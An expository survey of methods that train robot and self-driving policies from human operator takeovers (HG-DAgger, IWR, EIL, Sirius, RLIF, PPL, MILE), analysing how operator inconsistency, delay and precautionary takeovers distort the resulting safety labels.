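# Human takeovers as safety labels for robots and self-driving cars: inconsistency, delay and overcaution

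## How a human takeover becomes a safety label

Robots and self-driving cars that learn their behaviour from data often work under the supervision of a person who can take control, such as a test driver, the owner of a car that steers itself, or a technician holding the remote controls of a robot arm. This person is the operator, and taking control from the machine is a takeover (many papers call it an intervention). Developers record takeovers because each one seems to show, without extra labelling work, that someone who knows the task thought the machine should not go on. They use the records to train the machine's policy, the learned rule that maps what the machine observes to what it does next. A safety label marks a state or an action in the training data as unsafe or acceptable, based on a takeover or the absence of one.

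The value of a takeover as a safety label depends on why and when the operator acted. Operators differ in what they tolerate, react late, lose attention over a long shift, and sometimes step in when nothing is wrong. A policy trained on their takeovers can be too risky in some situations and too cautious in others.

### Imitation learning and compounding error

The methods that turn takeovers into training data developed from imitation learning, in which a policy learns from examples of an expert doing the task. In the simplest form, behavioural cloning, the developer records what the expert observed and did, then fits a model that predicts the actions from the observations. ALVINN, an early self-driving system, learned highway driving this way from camera images and steering angles.

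Ordinary machine learning assumes that a model's predictions have no effect on the inputs it will see next. That holds for a spam filter and fails for a steering policy. A slightly wrong steering angle puts the car slightly off the expert's line, where the training data hold fewer examples, so the next error is likely to be larger. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Take a policy that makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, measured in the states that the expert visits. If mistakes had no consequences for later states, a run of T steps would contain Tε of them on average. Since they do have consequences, the guarantee is much weaker:

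$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

J is the total cost of a run, with the cost of each step between 0 and 1, π is the learned policy and π* is the expert. The square arises because the policy can go wrong at any of the T steps and may then stay wrong for all the steps that remain. If ε is one in a thousand and a run has 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes is 0.1 if mistakes don't compound and up to 10 if they do. This is a worst case, but on some problems a policy does that badly. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives an even higher worst case for continuous control, such as steering or moving an arm, where errors can grow exponentially.

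Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, trained a small quadrotor to steer between trees using a single camera. Their human pilots avoided trees early, so most of the demonstrations showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The learned controller was imperfect and sometimes flew straight at a trunk and got closer than any pilot had. Its training data contained no examples of the hard turn it needed there.

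### DAgger, and what it asks of people

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the developer trains a policy on the demonstrations. The policy then runs, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action he or she would have taken. The developer adds these state-action pairs to the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole set, and repeats the process. After some rounds, the data cover the states the learned policy reaches, including the bad ones.

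The test of DAgger with a human expert used a racing game whose track floats in space, so a bad turn ends in a fall. Training on more laps of expert driving did not reduce the falls, because the expert's laps were much alike and contained hardly any recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap (about 1,000 data points) per round, the kart had stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

DAgger's guarantee replaces T²ε with roughly uTε, where ε is now the error in states that the learner reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total error if the expert takes control immediately afterwards. If the expert can take over and recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the total error grows only in proportion to the length of the run. If the wrong action can't be corrected, u can be as large as the run is long, and the advantage over plain imitation disappears.

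All this assumes that an expert can name the right action at every moment while somebody else is driving. The drone pilots found that hard. Their joystick commands were recorded while the learned controller flew the drone, so they could not see the effect of their commands and tended to turn too hard. They also responded late because they could not predict what the controller would do next. Ross and colleagues drew a line on the pilot's screen to show where the current command would lead, and let the pilots label a replay at a third of the real speed. They also let the pilots take over or force a landing when a crash threatened. As a result, the training data contained few of the states just before a crash, and DAgger's guarantee holds only if some learnable policy can stay inside the region that the pilots considered safe.

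In another version of DAgger, the expert has part of the control. At each time step the machine carries out the expert's action with probability β and the learner's otherwise, and β shrinks from round to round. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argued that this works badly with human experts. A driver whose car responds to the wheel only some of the time feels something like a lag in the steering and adapts to it, so the recorded actions are no longer what the driver would have done in sole control. Similarly, they note that pilots who know a control system has reduced their authority often respond with more force than they need, and a series of such overcorrections can set an aircraft oscillating. In their simulated driving test, the policy trained with DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when β was lower. They offer perceived lag as a hypothesis for this, and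 the evidence doesn't support much more than that.

Researchers disagree about whether training a policy requires querying an expert repeatedly. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) finds that, in principle, it does not. According to the paper, adding noise to the expert's actions during the original demonstrations yields enough examples of recovery, and action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at once, keeps the learned behaviour stable. This weakens one argument for collecting takeovers. The practical argument still holds, because a car on a public road already has an operator in it and takeovers will happen anyway.

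### The HG-DAgger loop

Kelly and colleagues proposed human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), in which the operator has either full control or none, and chooses which. A gate is the rule or person that decides at each moment whether the policy or the operator is in control.

1. The developer trains a first policy by behavioural cloning on ordinary demonstrations.
2. The policy drives while the operator watches.
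3. When the operator judges that the car has entered an unsafe state, he or she takes control and steers back to a safe one, without any interference from the policy.
4. The system records the operator's actions during these recoveries and at no other time.
5. The operator hands control back and the policy drives on.
6. At the end of the round the developer adds the recordings to all the earlier data, retrains the policy and starts again from step 2.

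Kelly and colleagues write the set of states that the operator considers safe as P, the permitted set. The gate is then

$$g(x) = 1 \text{ if } x \notin P, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where x is the state of the car and its surroundings, and 1 means that the operator has control. Round i of the loop produces the dataset

$$D_i = \{(O(x_t),\ \pi_H(x_t)) \;:\; g(x_t) = 1,\ x_t \in \xi_i\}$$

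in which ξᵢ is all the driving done in that round, π_H(x_t) is the operator's action at time t, and O(x_t) is the part of the state that the policy can observe.

The difference between x and O(x) matters because the operator has eyes, ears and experience of traffic, while the policy has only its sensors. For example, an operator may brake hard because a child on the pavement has just looked round at a ball. If the policy's inputs don't capture that look, the dataset pairs hard braking with an observation in which nothing looks wrong.

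The dataset also leaves out everything that happened under the policy's control, including near misses that the operator let pass and the bad driving that provoked a takeover. In HG-DAgger, the operator's judgement of safety affects training only by determining which states have a corrective action, whereas later methods also use the driving before the takeover. (HG-DAgger does log how uncertain the policy was at each takeover, and uses this to set a threshold for estimating risk.) P exists only in the operator's mind, so the takeovers are the only evidence of where its boundary lies.

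The driving experiment was small and is now mostly of historical interest. A car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane, one-way road, with an obstacle about every 30 metres. Kelly and colleagues collected 10,000 labelled actions for the first policy, then ran five rounds of about 2,000 more for each method. The last HG-DAgger round was shorter because the policy was by then driving well enough that the driver had little to correct. They ran the experiment in simulation and again with a real car, an MG fitted with laser sensors. For the real car, the obstacles and road markings were still simulated. A driver who could see both sent commands through an auxiliary wheel and pedals while a separate safety driver monitored the car.

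On the test vehicle, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and no road departures. Plain behavioural cloning had one collision and six departures, and DAgger had one of each. The rates per metre imply that these other two policies drove about a kilometre each, and DAgger's results differ from HG-DAgger's by only two events. Kelly and colleagues say the data are too few for firm conclusions and present the result as a reason for further trials. The simulated tests, where HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than both other methods, are somewhat stronger evidence. Neither test compared different operators. Hitting a simulated car also has no consequences for the driver, which may well affect how soon the driver takes over.

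According to a footnote in the paper, the method does not suit domains in which the human expert cannot quickly see and react to danger. This limit follows from the formula for the gate, in which the operator takes control at the moment the state leaves P.

### Inconsistency, delay and overcaution

Suppose a car on a straight road drifts towards the right-hand edge at 0.3 metres per second, and its policy won't correct the drift. A reviewer with the full recording would say that a takeover was warranted once the wheels were one metre from the edge. Three operators watch the drift. Ana takes the wheel at one metre. Ben knows the car well and lets it run to 55 centimetres before he takes over. Carla would have acted at one metre, but she was checking a mirror and takes the wheel a second and a half later, when the car is also 55 centimetres from the edge.

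Ana and Ben have different takeover thresholds, meaning they tolerate different amounts of expected or accumulated error before taking over. Inconsistency is variation in this threshold, between operators or in one operator from one hour to the next. The operator who steps in less is not necessarily better. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that fewer interventions may lower costs but that withholding help the robot needs can undermine safety.

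Carla's fault is delay. Takeover delay is the time between the error that warranted a takeover and the takeover itself, and hers is 1.5 seconds. Ben's delay is also 1.5 seconds when measured from outside. The log shows both taking over at the same distance from the edge, so a developer who reads only the log cannot tell that Ben did so by choice and Carla through inattention. They need different remedies: clearer instructions for Ben and perhaps a shorter shift for Carla. In HG-DAgger, both recordings lack corrective steering between one metre and 55 centimetres from the edge, so the first correction the policy learns from comes late and is probably sharper than the one Ana would have given.

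Suppose instead that the car was moving right to give a cyclist room, and that the policy would have steered back at 80 centimetres. Ana's takeover at one metre is then a precautionary takeover, one after which replay or review finds that no harm would have followed without it. The dataset still receives the same steering correction at one metre from the edge. After enough corrections like it, the policy may keep to the middle of the lane and pass cyclists too closely, or stay behind them. This is overcaution, which means giving up task performance to avoid states that were in fact acceptably safe. It does not necessarily make the driving safer, because passing too closely puts cyclists at risk.

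All three faults fit into Kelly and colleagues' gate with a small change. For an operator k who reacts d seconds late, the gate is closer to

$$g_k(x_t) = 1 \text{ if } x_{t-d} \notin P_k$$

Inconsistency means P_k varies from person to person or from hour to hour. Delay means d is greater than zero. An operator makes precautionary takeovers when P_k leaves out states that are acceptably safe. The policy trains on the gate's outcome and has no access to P_k or d.

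Logs from cars on the road contain at least two of these faults. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which used 11,162 takeover segments from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, reports that drivers often intervene too late or unnecessarily. Navigation errors, such as missing a turn on the route, made up 35.8% of the problems in the raw logs. A driver who takes over to make a turn may have seen no danger, but a method that treats every takeover as a warning will still count it as one. The logs were still useful as they stood, since training the deployed model simply to imitate the recorded driving raised its success rate in reconstructed traffic scenes from 70.87% to 75.30%.

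### Operator corrections in language-driven robots

Kelly and colleagues' driving policy took seven numbers as input, such as the car's speed and its distance to the lane edges. Developers now use much the same loop to train vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a plain-language instruction and output robot motions. *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes such a model for folding clothes. When the robot gets into trouble, a human expert takes over completely and guides it back to a workable state. The developers then retrain the model on the data from all the rounds together. *UniIntervene++* (2026), which proposes that a learned agent time the interventions, notes that existing systems of this kind generally leave the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and make the correction.

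More complicated hardware makes takeovers harder to record. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, used human-gated DAgger on a two-armed robot with 20 controlled joints in each hand. When an operator took over, their fingers were seldom in the same pose as the robot's, so the first recorded motion could be the robot's hand jumping to match the operator's rather than recovering from the error. Zhu and colleagues therefore rolled the robot back to a saved pose from before the failure, had the operator match it, and gradually blended in the operator's hand commands over two seconds.

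The best-documented case is π*0.6, a model that the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). The robot tries each task many times, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learns from these results to estimate how far the robot is from finishing. Actions that leave the robot sufficiently closer to finishing than the network predicted get a positive label, and the rest get a negative one. The policy trains on both kinds of action with the label as an extra input, and when deployed it runs with the label set to positive.

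In some attempts, an expert stands by and can take over. For box assembly, each of two training rounds used 600 attempts without human help and 360 with interventions. After the second round, the robot completed about twice as many boxes per hour as at the start, and it folded and labelled them within the time limit in about 90% of attempts. The experiment does not show how much the corrections contributed to these results. On the easier task of folding T-shirts and shorts, the same method achieved a success rate above 90% without any corrections.

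Human corrections skip the second network's assessment. Amin and colleagues label all of them positive, which they call reasonable on the assumption that experts always provide good corrective actions. But in the same paper, they also write that taking over disrupts the robot's work and that even expert operators cannot guarantee interventions of consistent quality, which is why they rely on corrections mainly for large mistakes. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), on a humanoid robot for shops, adopts the same method and convention. It gives human corrections a positive signal whatever their estimated advantage, so a correction that came late or was unnecessary gets the same label as a good one.

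## What each training method takes from a takeover

Amin and colleagues label every human correction as good, which uses only what the operator did after taking control. The timing of a takeover also shows when the operator stopped trusting the policy, and the policy's behaviour just before that moment is presumably what the operator objected to. For the rest of the run, the operator watched without intervening, which suggests that the driving was acceptable. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) note in *MILE* that interactive methods usually ignore the feedback implied by not intervening.

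Training methods differ in which of the four signals they use and in how they turn them into a loss (a number that training pushes down) or a reward (a number that training pushes up). In the following example, a car's policy acts ten times a second, and a run lasts ten seconds, or 100 steps. The policy drives for steps 1 to 60 and drifts towards the edge of the road. At 6 seconds the operator takes over and steers back to the middle of the lane during steps 61 to 80. At 8 seconds the operator hands control back, and the policy drives steps 81 to 100 without trouble.

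HG-DAgger copies the operator's 20 steps and discards the other 80.

### Giving the corrections more weight

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, argue that throwing away the policy's own steps causes trouble in the next round. A policy that trains without them may behave quite differently from the one the operator has just corrected, and so make new mistakes in places where nobody has corrected it yet. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), copies the policy's steps as well as the operator's, but gives the operator's more weight:

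$$q(s,a) \propto \alpha\,\rho_I(s,a) + \rho_R(s,a)$$

Here q is the mix of state-action pairs that the policy trains on, ρ_I is the distribution of the operator's steps, ρ_R is the distribution of the policy's own steps, and α is the extra weight. In practice Mandlekar and colleagues draw half of every training batch from each group, and the policy minimises

$$\|\pi_\theta(s_I) - a_I\|^2 + \|\pi_\theta(s_R) - a_R\|^2$$

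where (s_I, a_I) is an operator's step and (s_R, a_R) is one of the policy's. If the example run were the whole dataset, each operator step would count four times as much as each policy step, because there are 80 of one and 20 of the other. On a scale where ordinary copying has weight 1, that is 2.5 against about 0.63. The policy's steps include those just before 6 seconds, when the car was drifting off the road, and IWR copies them too.

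This is less odd on the tasks IWR was built for, where a takeover is a sign of difficulty more than of danger. A robot arm pushing a coffee pod into a narrow slot must get a short sequence of movements exactly right, but can be fairly careless elsewhere. Operators tend to step in when the arm struggles at such a bottleneck and hand back control once it is through, so the extra weight falls on the hardest part of the task.

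Human operators supervised simulated robots in the experiments, because the pandemic had cut the team off from its robot arms. They watched a video stream in a web browser and controlled the arm by moving a smartphone. One operator worked on threading a rod through a ring, and three worked on the coffee task. Each began with 30 demonstrations and then did three rounds of takeovers. On the coffee task, the average success rate rose from 52.0% for the first policy to 69.6% with HG-DAgger and 87.5% with IWR. Using the effort to collect more complete demonstrations instead gave 64.9%. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each training run, so they somewhat overstate every method's performance.

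When Mandlekar and colleagues trained IWR on the data that HG-DAgger had collected, it still reached 85.6% on the coffee task, so most of the difference between the methods lies in how they use the data. On the threading task, full IWR reached 87.3%, while a version that pooled all the steps without reweighting them reached only 74.7%, no better than HG-DAgger. Copying the policy's own steps seems to help only if the corrections are weighted more heavily.

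### Marking the run-up as bad and untouched driving as good

In *Learning from Interventions* (2020), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues proposed Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which uses all four signals. They keep HG-DAgger's assumption that the operator takes over as soon as the policy leaves an acceptable set, which they define as the state-action pairs that are good enough. They treat the absence of a takeover as a sign that the policy is still in that set. The policy only has to drive well enough that the operator doesn't step in, even if the operator would drive differently.

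EIL learns a cost Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the policy takes the action with the lowest cost. A fixed threshold B separates good enough from bad. Each run then supplies three kinds of constraint on Q:

- For the policy's steps well before a takeover, or with no takeover after them, the cost should be at most B.
- For the policy's last steps before a takeover, the cost should be above B.
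- For the operator's steps, the cost of the operator's action should be lower than that of any other action available.

The loss adds up the violations. Each term below is zero while its constraint holds and grows in proportion to the violation:

$$\ell = \sum_{\text{good}} \max(0,\, Q - B) \;+\; \sum_{\text{bad}} \max(0,\, B - Q) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{operator}} \sum_{a'} \max(0,\, Q(s,a) - Q(s,a'))$$

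The constant λ sets how much copying the operator matters compared with staying in the good set, and Spencer and colleagues used 1.

The steps marked bad form the pre-takeover window, which Spencer and colleagues made 15 steps long in their experiments. In the example, EIL therefore marks steps 46 to 60 as bad and steps 1 to 45 and 81 to 100 as good, and copies steps 61 to 80. They matched the window to the car's planning horizon of 15 steps (about 3 metres), because a car that ended up in a bad state had typically been steering towards it for that long. They did not base the length on the operator's reaction time, which they considered much shorter. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) drops the assumption of a short reaction time for operators who react late.

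A step that EIL marks as good influences the policy less than a step that IWR copies. Once the step's cost is below B, its loss is zero, and the policy can still choose another action. This matters in driving, where many slightly different steering angles are fine.

Spencer and colleagues also derive performance guarantees for parts of the loss. A policy trained on only the first two terms can learn from an emergency stop button, which supplies no corrective actions. Keeping only the last term gives HG-DAgger, and the guarantee then covers only how well the policy imitates recoveries. The policy may still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that require recovery.

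In most of the experiments, the supervisor was a program that scored the simulated car's actions with a cost function the researchers had tuned by hand, and took over whenever the cost passed a threshold. EIL learned faster than HG-DAgger, DAgger and behavioural cloning. Changing the threshold showed that supervision can be too strict as well as too lax. A program that took over at the slightest error kept the learner from reaching varied states, so the expert had to do more of the driving. The learner had too little to learn from when the program almost never took over.

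A human expert then supervised a real one-tenth-scale car as it learned to take a right turn without hitting anything. HG-DAgger learned the turn sooner, with 223 steps of human control against 311 for EIL. But after 24 rounds its steering was about 60% jerkier than EIL's, which Spencer and colleagues attribute to a dataset made up largely of abrupt recoveries. EIL's car stayed slightly closer to obstacles on average (0.40 metres against 0.44), and both drove much closer than the human did (0.68 metres). The test used one corner and one expert, who was told to intervene as consistently as possible, so it provides little evidence of what EIL would learn from an ordinary operator.

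### Weighting the data by class

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, describe Sirius, a system in which robot arms do their work under supervision while the policy keeps learning from the results. Like EIL it has a pre-takeover window, but it uses the window to choose what to copy. Every step belongs to one of four classes: demonstrations, operator corrections, ordinary policy steps, and policy steps in the window. The policy maximises

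$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,w(c)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\right], \qquad w(c) = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

where P(c) is the share of the data that belongs to class c and P*(c) is the share that the developers want it to have. Liu and colleagues set the target for corrections at one half and the target for the window at zero. Demonstrations keep their natural share, and ordinary policy steps make up the rest.

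Sirius also uses a window of 15 steps, but for a different reason. Its operator took about 2 seconds on average to react to a mistake, roughly the time the robot needed for 15 actions. At the example's ten steps a second, a 2-second delay would give a window of 20 steps. If the window stays at 15 for comparison with EIL, Sirius gives the operator's 20 steps a weight of 2.5, the 15 steps before the takeover a weight of 0, and the other 65 policy steps a weight of about 0.77.

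A weight of zero removes the 15 steps from training but does not teach the policy to avoid them, although Liu and colleagues describe these steps as low in quality. If the car returns to the state at step 50, the loss does not discourage it from repeating what it did. Any improvement has to come from corrections and good driving recorded in similar states.

People supervised all the Sirius experiments, with one operator for each task. Two tasks were simulated, and in the other two a real arm inserted gears and packed coffee pods. After three rounds, Sirius beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real arm. Each real-robot figure comes from a single training run and 32 trials, so the size of that gain is uncertain. A smaller test in the two simulated tasks is more useful for judging takeovers as safety labels. Success fell when Liu and colleagues treated the steps before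 a takeover as ordinary policy steps. Copying those steps therefore seems to do harm, which counts against IWR.

Runs with many takeovers were also the ones worth keeping. One simulated task produced more than 3,000 runs, but only 500 could be stored. Discarding the runs with the fewest takeovers preserved the policy's performance, which none of the other four methods of choosing what to discard did.

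Sirius no longer has the best reported results. *ARMADA* (2025) reports that its system, which detects failures automatically, cut the human intervention rate by 23.3 percentage points over three evaluation rounds, while Sirius cut it by 8.8. However, ARMADA needed more human help than Sirius in the first round.

### Penalising the takeover

The methods described so far all rely on the operator driving well. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLIF* that people often notice a mistake more easily than they correct it. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision is right that something was wrong, but a policy would do better to learn not to get that close than to copy the braking.

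RLIF stands for reinforcement learning via intervention feedback. In reinforcement learning a policy tries out actions and learns to prefer those that lead to higher total reward. The only reward in RLIF is a takeover penalty:

$$r_t = -1 \text{ if the operator takes over at step } t+1, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

In the example, step 60 gets −1 and all the other steps get 0, including those the operator drove. The operator's steps stay in the data as examples of what can happen, but the method doesn't train the policy to copy them.

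Steps before step 60 still get some of the blame, because reinforcement learning estimates the total future reward from each state. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less, and Luo and colleagues used 0.99 per step. If every run that passed through the state at step 46 ended in the same takeover, the estimate for that state would be −0.99¹⁴, or about −0.87. At step 10 it would be about −0.6. If other runs pass through the state at step 10 without a takeover, its estimate rises towards zero. RLIF therefore needs no window, but it needs enough runs to show where the trouble started. It also has no reward for completing the task, so a policy that avoids takeovers but gets nothing done scores as well as one that avoids them and completes the task.

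Luo and colleagues separate two abilities of the operator. One is skill in driving, which they represent by a policy π_exp. The other is skill in judging, which they represent by a second policy π_ref whose standards the operator applies when deciding whether to step in. The shortfall of the learned policy compared with the best possible policy π* is then at most

$$\min\{V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi_{ref}},\; V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi_{exp}}\} + \frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

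V is the total reward a policy earns on the real task, γ is the discount factor, and ε measures how often the learned policy's actions differ from the operator's or from those of π_ref. The takeover threshold δ is how much worse the policy's action must be than the operator's before the operator intervenes. The corresponding bound for DAgger replaces the minimum with the driving term alone. With RLIF, an operator who judges well but drives badly can therefore still train a good policy, provided the bound's assumptions hold, including that takeovers are more likely when the policy's action really is worse.

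In the main experiments, Luo and colleagues used programs as supervisors so that they could vary the two abilities separately. On a simulated two-legged walker, they used an expert that scored about 20, on a scale where a reference expert gets 100. With this expert, HG-DAgger scored 12 and RLIF scored 103. When the same expert took over at random moments, RLIF scored 19, so nearly all the useful information came from the timing. The contrast was weaker on a simulated hopping robot, where RLIF still scored 75 with random takeovers by a poor expert. But behavioural cloning alone scored 65 there, so much of that 75 may come from the expert runs in the initial data.

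The walker result of 103 also depends on a nearly perfect judge. The program that decided when to take over in that experiment used the standards of an expert that scored 110. When the standards came from an expert at 60% of the reference score, RLIF's result with the same weak driver fell to 67, and with an expert at 10% it fell to 34. RLIF replaces the assumption that operators drive well with the assumption that they take over at the right moments, which may well also be false for real operators.

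A human operator supervised two tasks on a real robot arm. After six rounds, which took about 20 minutes, RLIF fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in all 20 test trials. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials. So the penalty can work with a real person's timing, at least when tasks last no more than 5 seconds and an attentive researcher supervises them.

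### Preferences about predicted states

EIL and RLIF treat a takeover as evidence that something before it was wrong. PPL, the method in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), instead predicts where the car would go over the next ten steps, or one second, if it kept repeating the action the policy has just proposed. The operator sees this path on the screen, updated every second, and takes over if it leads to a crash or off the road.

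The takeover then counts as a preference. In the example the policy proposes at 6 seconds to keep the wheel straight, and the operator steers left. PPL assumes that steering left would also have been better in each of the first few states on the predicted path, where the car is a little closer to the edge each time. For each of these predicted states s̃ it stores the operator's action a⁺ and the policy's proposal a⁻, and it adds a preference term to the usual loss for copying the operator:

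$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(a^+ \mid \tilde{s}) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(a^- \mid \tilde{s})\big)$$

Here σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The term shrinks as the policy makes a⁺ more likely than a⁻. None of these states occurred, because the operator had already taken over, so PPL teaches the policy about dangerous states without the car entering them.

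Increasing L, the number of predicted states to label, teaches the policy more about the states it would have reached but makes the labels less reliable, because steering that suits the current position may be wrong half a second later. Cai and colleagues' bound on the policy's shortfall contains one error term that falls as L grows and another that rises. Their driving policies learned fastest with L = 4.

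In a driving simulator with a real person supervising, PPL reached a success rate of 76% after 10,000 steps, of which the person drove 2,900. The best of the earlier methods reached 46%, IWR reached 23% and EIL reached 1%. The human expert succeeded in 95% of runs. Cai and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and EIL may have been at a disadvantage because it was originally tested with a choice of 64 fixed manoeuvres, whereas this car had continuous steering and acceleration.

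For the detailed tests and the two robot-arm tasks, trained neural networks stood in for people, partly because results with people vary a lot from trial to trial. On the driving task, the network took over whenever the predicted path included a crash or left the road, or when the car was too slow. With this supervisor, PPL reached an 81% success rate and needed 1,800 steps of expert control. The person had to drive about 60% more than the network and got a slightly worse policy, although Cai and colleagues did not design the study to compare the two. PPL also needs to copy the operator's actions, since the preference term alone gave a success rate of 4%. Copying alone gave 42%.

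### What happens to each step

The table shows how each method treats the example run, with a window of 15 steps for EIL and Sirius. The weights are relative to ordinary copying, which has a weight of 1, and are calculated as if this run were the whole dataset.

| Method | Steps 1–45 (policy) | Steps 46–60 (policy, just before takeover) | Steps 61–80 (operator) | Steps 81–100 (policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
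| HG-DAgger | ignored | ignored | copied | ignored |
| IWR | copied, weight 0.63 | copied, weight 0.63 | copied, weight 2.5 | copied, weight 0.63 |
| EIL | good | bad | copied | good |
| Sirius | copied, weight 0.77 | ignored (weight 0) | copied, weight 2.5 | copied, weight 0.77 |
| RLIF | good (reward 0) | step 60 bad (reward −1), the rest good (reward 0) | good (reward 0) | good (reward 0) |
| PPL | ignored | ignored | copied, and the policy's proposal marked worse in four predicted states | ignored |

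"Good" is a weak label for RLIF, because the learned estimates for the steps before step 60 fall along with it.

### Which faults each method is exposed to

If the operator took over late and the drift that warranted the takeover began at step 31, EIL marks steps 31 to 45 as good even though the car was already going wrong. IWR copies the whole drift, and Sirius copies the first half. HG-DAgger and PPL treat none of it as good, but they also get no example of the gentle correction that would have been right at step 31. RLIF handles the delay best in principle, because its penalty spreads back past any fixed window. If the operator misses the drift altogether and the car happens to recover, the four methods that learn from the absence of a takeover (IWR, EIL, Sirius and RLIF) treat the whole run as acceptable driving. HG-DAgger and PPL learn nothing from it, which is safer.

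A needless takeover reverses much of this. Suppose the policy would have corrected the drift by itself at step 65. RLIF still penalises step 60, as it does at every takeover, and EIL marks 15 acceptable steps as bad. HG-DAgger never labels the policy's earlier actions as bad, so its only error is to copy 20 steps of unnecessary steering. Sirius copies the same steering with extra weight and loses 15 usable steps, though that loss hardly matters. With RLIF and EIL, later runs can correct the error, because passing through the same states without a takeover counts in the policy's favour. PPL marks the policy's proposal as worse in states that the car never reached, and later successful driving can't outweigh this mistaken preference because PPL ignores driving without takeovers. HG-DAgger has a milder form of this weakness, because its only examples from those states are the operator's.

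When operators disagree about when to take over, the effect on training depends on whether the method uses data from the more tolerant operator's shift. In the earlier example, Ana took the wheel one metre from the edge and Ben at 55 centimetres. At one metre, HG-DAgger records Ana's correction and nothing from Ben, so the policy learns only from the more cautious operator there. IWR also trains the policy on its own uncorrected steering from Ben's shift. With one step from each shift, weighted as in the table, the squared error is smallest when the policy steers four fifths of the way from its old action to Ana's.

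At 0.3 metres per second, EIL's 15-step window covers 45 centimetres. Ben's takeover therefore marks the stretch from one metre to 55 centimetres as bad, as a reviewer with the full recording would. Ana's marks the stretch from 1.45 metres to one metre as bad, although nothing was wrong yet and Ben's runs label the same stretch good. The two terms of the loss then pull the cost of those states towards B, the threshold between good and bad. The difference in timing has little effect on RLIF. At the step where Ana takes over, her takeover contributes −1 to the estimate and Ben's contributes −0.86, because it comes 15 steps later. The effect would be larger if Ben never took over, since the estimate would then settle somewhere between −1 and 0, depending on who had supervised more of the runs.

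These experiments give little idea of how large such effects are with real operators. Mandlekar and colleagues averaged their results across three operators. Liu and colleagues used one operator per task, and they warn that their results may reflect that person's skill, familiarity with the system and tolerance for risk.

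## Why operators disagree about when to take over

Two people watching the same robot may take over at different moments because they differ in how much risk they tolerate, what they expect of the robot, or how much trouble it is for them to step in. MILE, Korkmaz and Bıyık's method for learning from takeovers and from their absence, includes a formula for the operator's decision that treats these reasons separately.

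### Beliefs, stakes and effort

In MILE, the operator compares what he or she would do with what the robot seems likely to do. The probability of a takeover in state s is

$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s) = \Phi\big(Q(s,a_H) - \mathbb{E}[Q(s,a_R)] - c\big)$$

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, or how well the task should go from there. The operator's own action is a_H, and a_R is what the operator thinks the robot will do, averaged over the possibilities. The operator has to guess a_R because they can't see the robot's actions in advance. The constant c is the effort of stepping in. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and −1 becomes 16%. The probability of a takeover therefore rises gradually with the expected gain, reaching 50% when the gain equals the effort.

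Korkmaz and Bıyık's example is a household robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. To put invented numbers on it, suppose the operator sees a 20% chance that the robot will knock the jar off, the jar is glass and its loss costs 10 points, the operator could prevent the loss, and c is 1. The expected gain from a takeover is 2 points, and its probability is Φ(2 − 1), or 84%. Each of the three reasons can lower this figure by itself:

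- If the operator trusts the robot more and puts the chance at 5%, the probability of a takeover falls to 31%.
- If the jar is plastic and its fall costs only 1 point, it falls to 21%.
- If the controls are awkward and c is 3, it falls to 16%.

Some independent evidence suggests that people's sense of risk depends more on how dangerous an accident would be than on how possible it seems. In *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025), people rated videos of automated cars online. In predicting how risky they found a scene, danger had a regression weight of 0.770 and possibility had a weight of 0.299. Two operators who agree about the odds of a crash may therefore still disagree about the risk.

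The robot doesn't have access to Q, so MILE needs a substitute. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the operator chooses better actions exponentially more often than worse ones. The difference in value between two actions then equals the difference between their log probabilities under the operator's policy. MILE trains one network to represent that policy and another to represent what the operator believes about the robot, so that together they predict when the operator takes over and what he or she then does.

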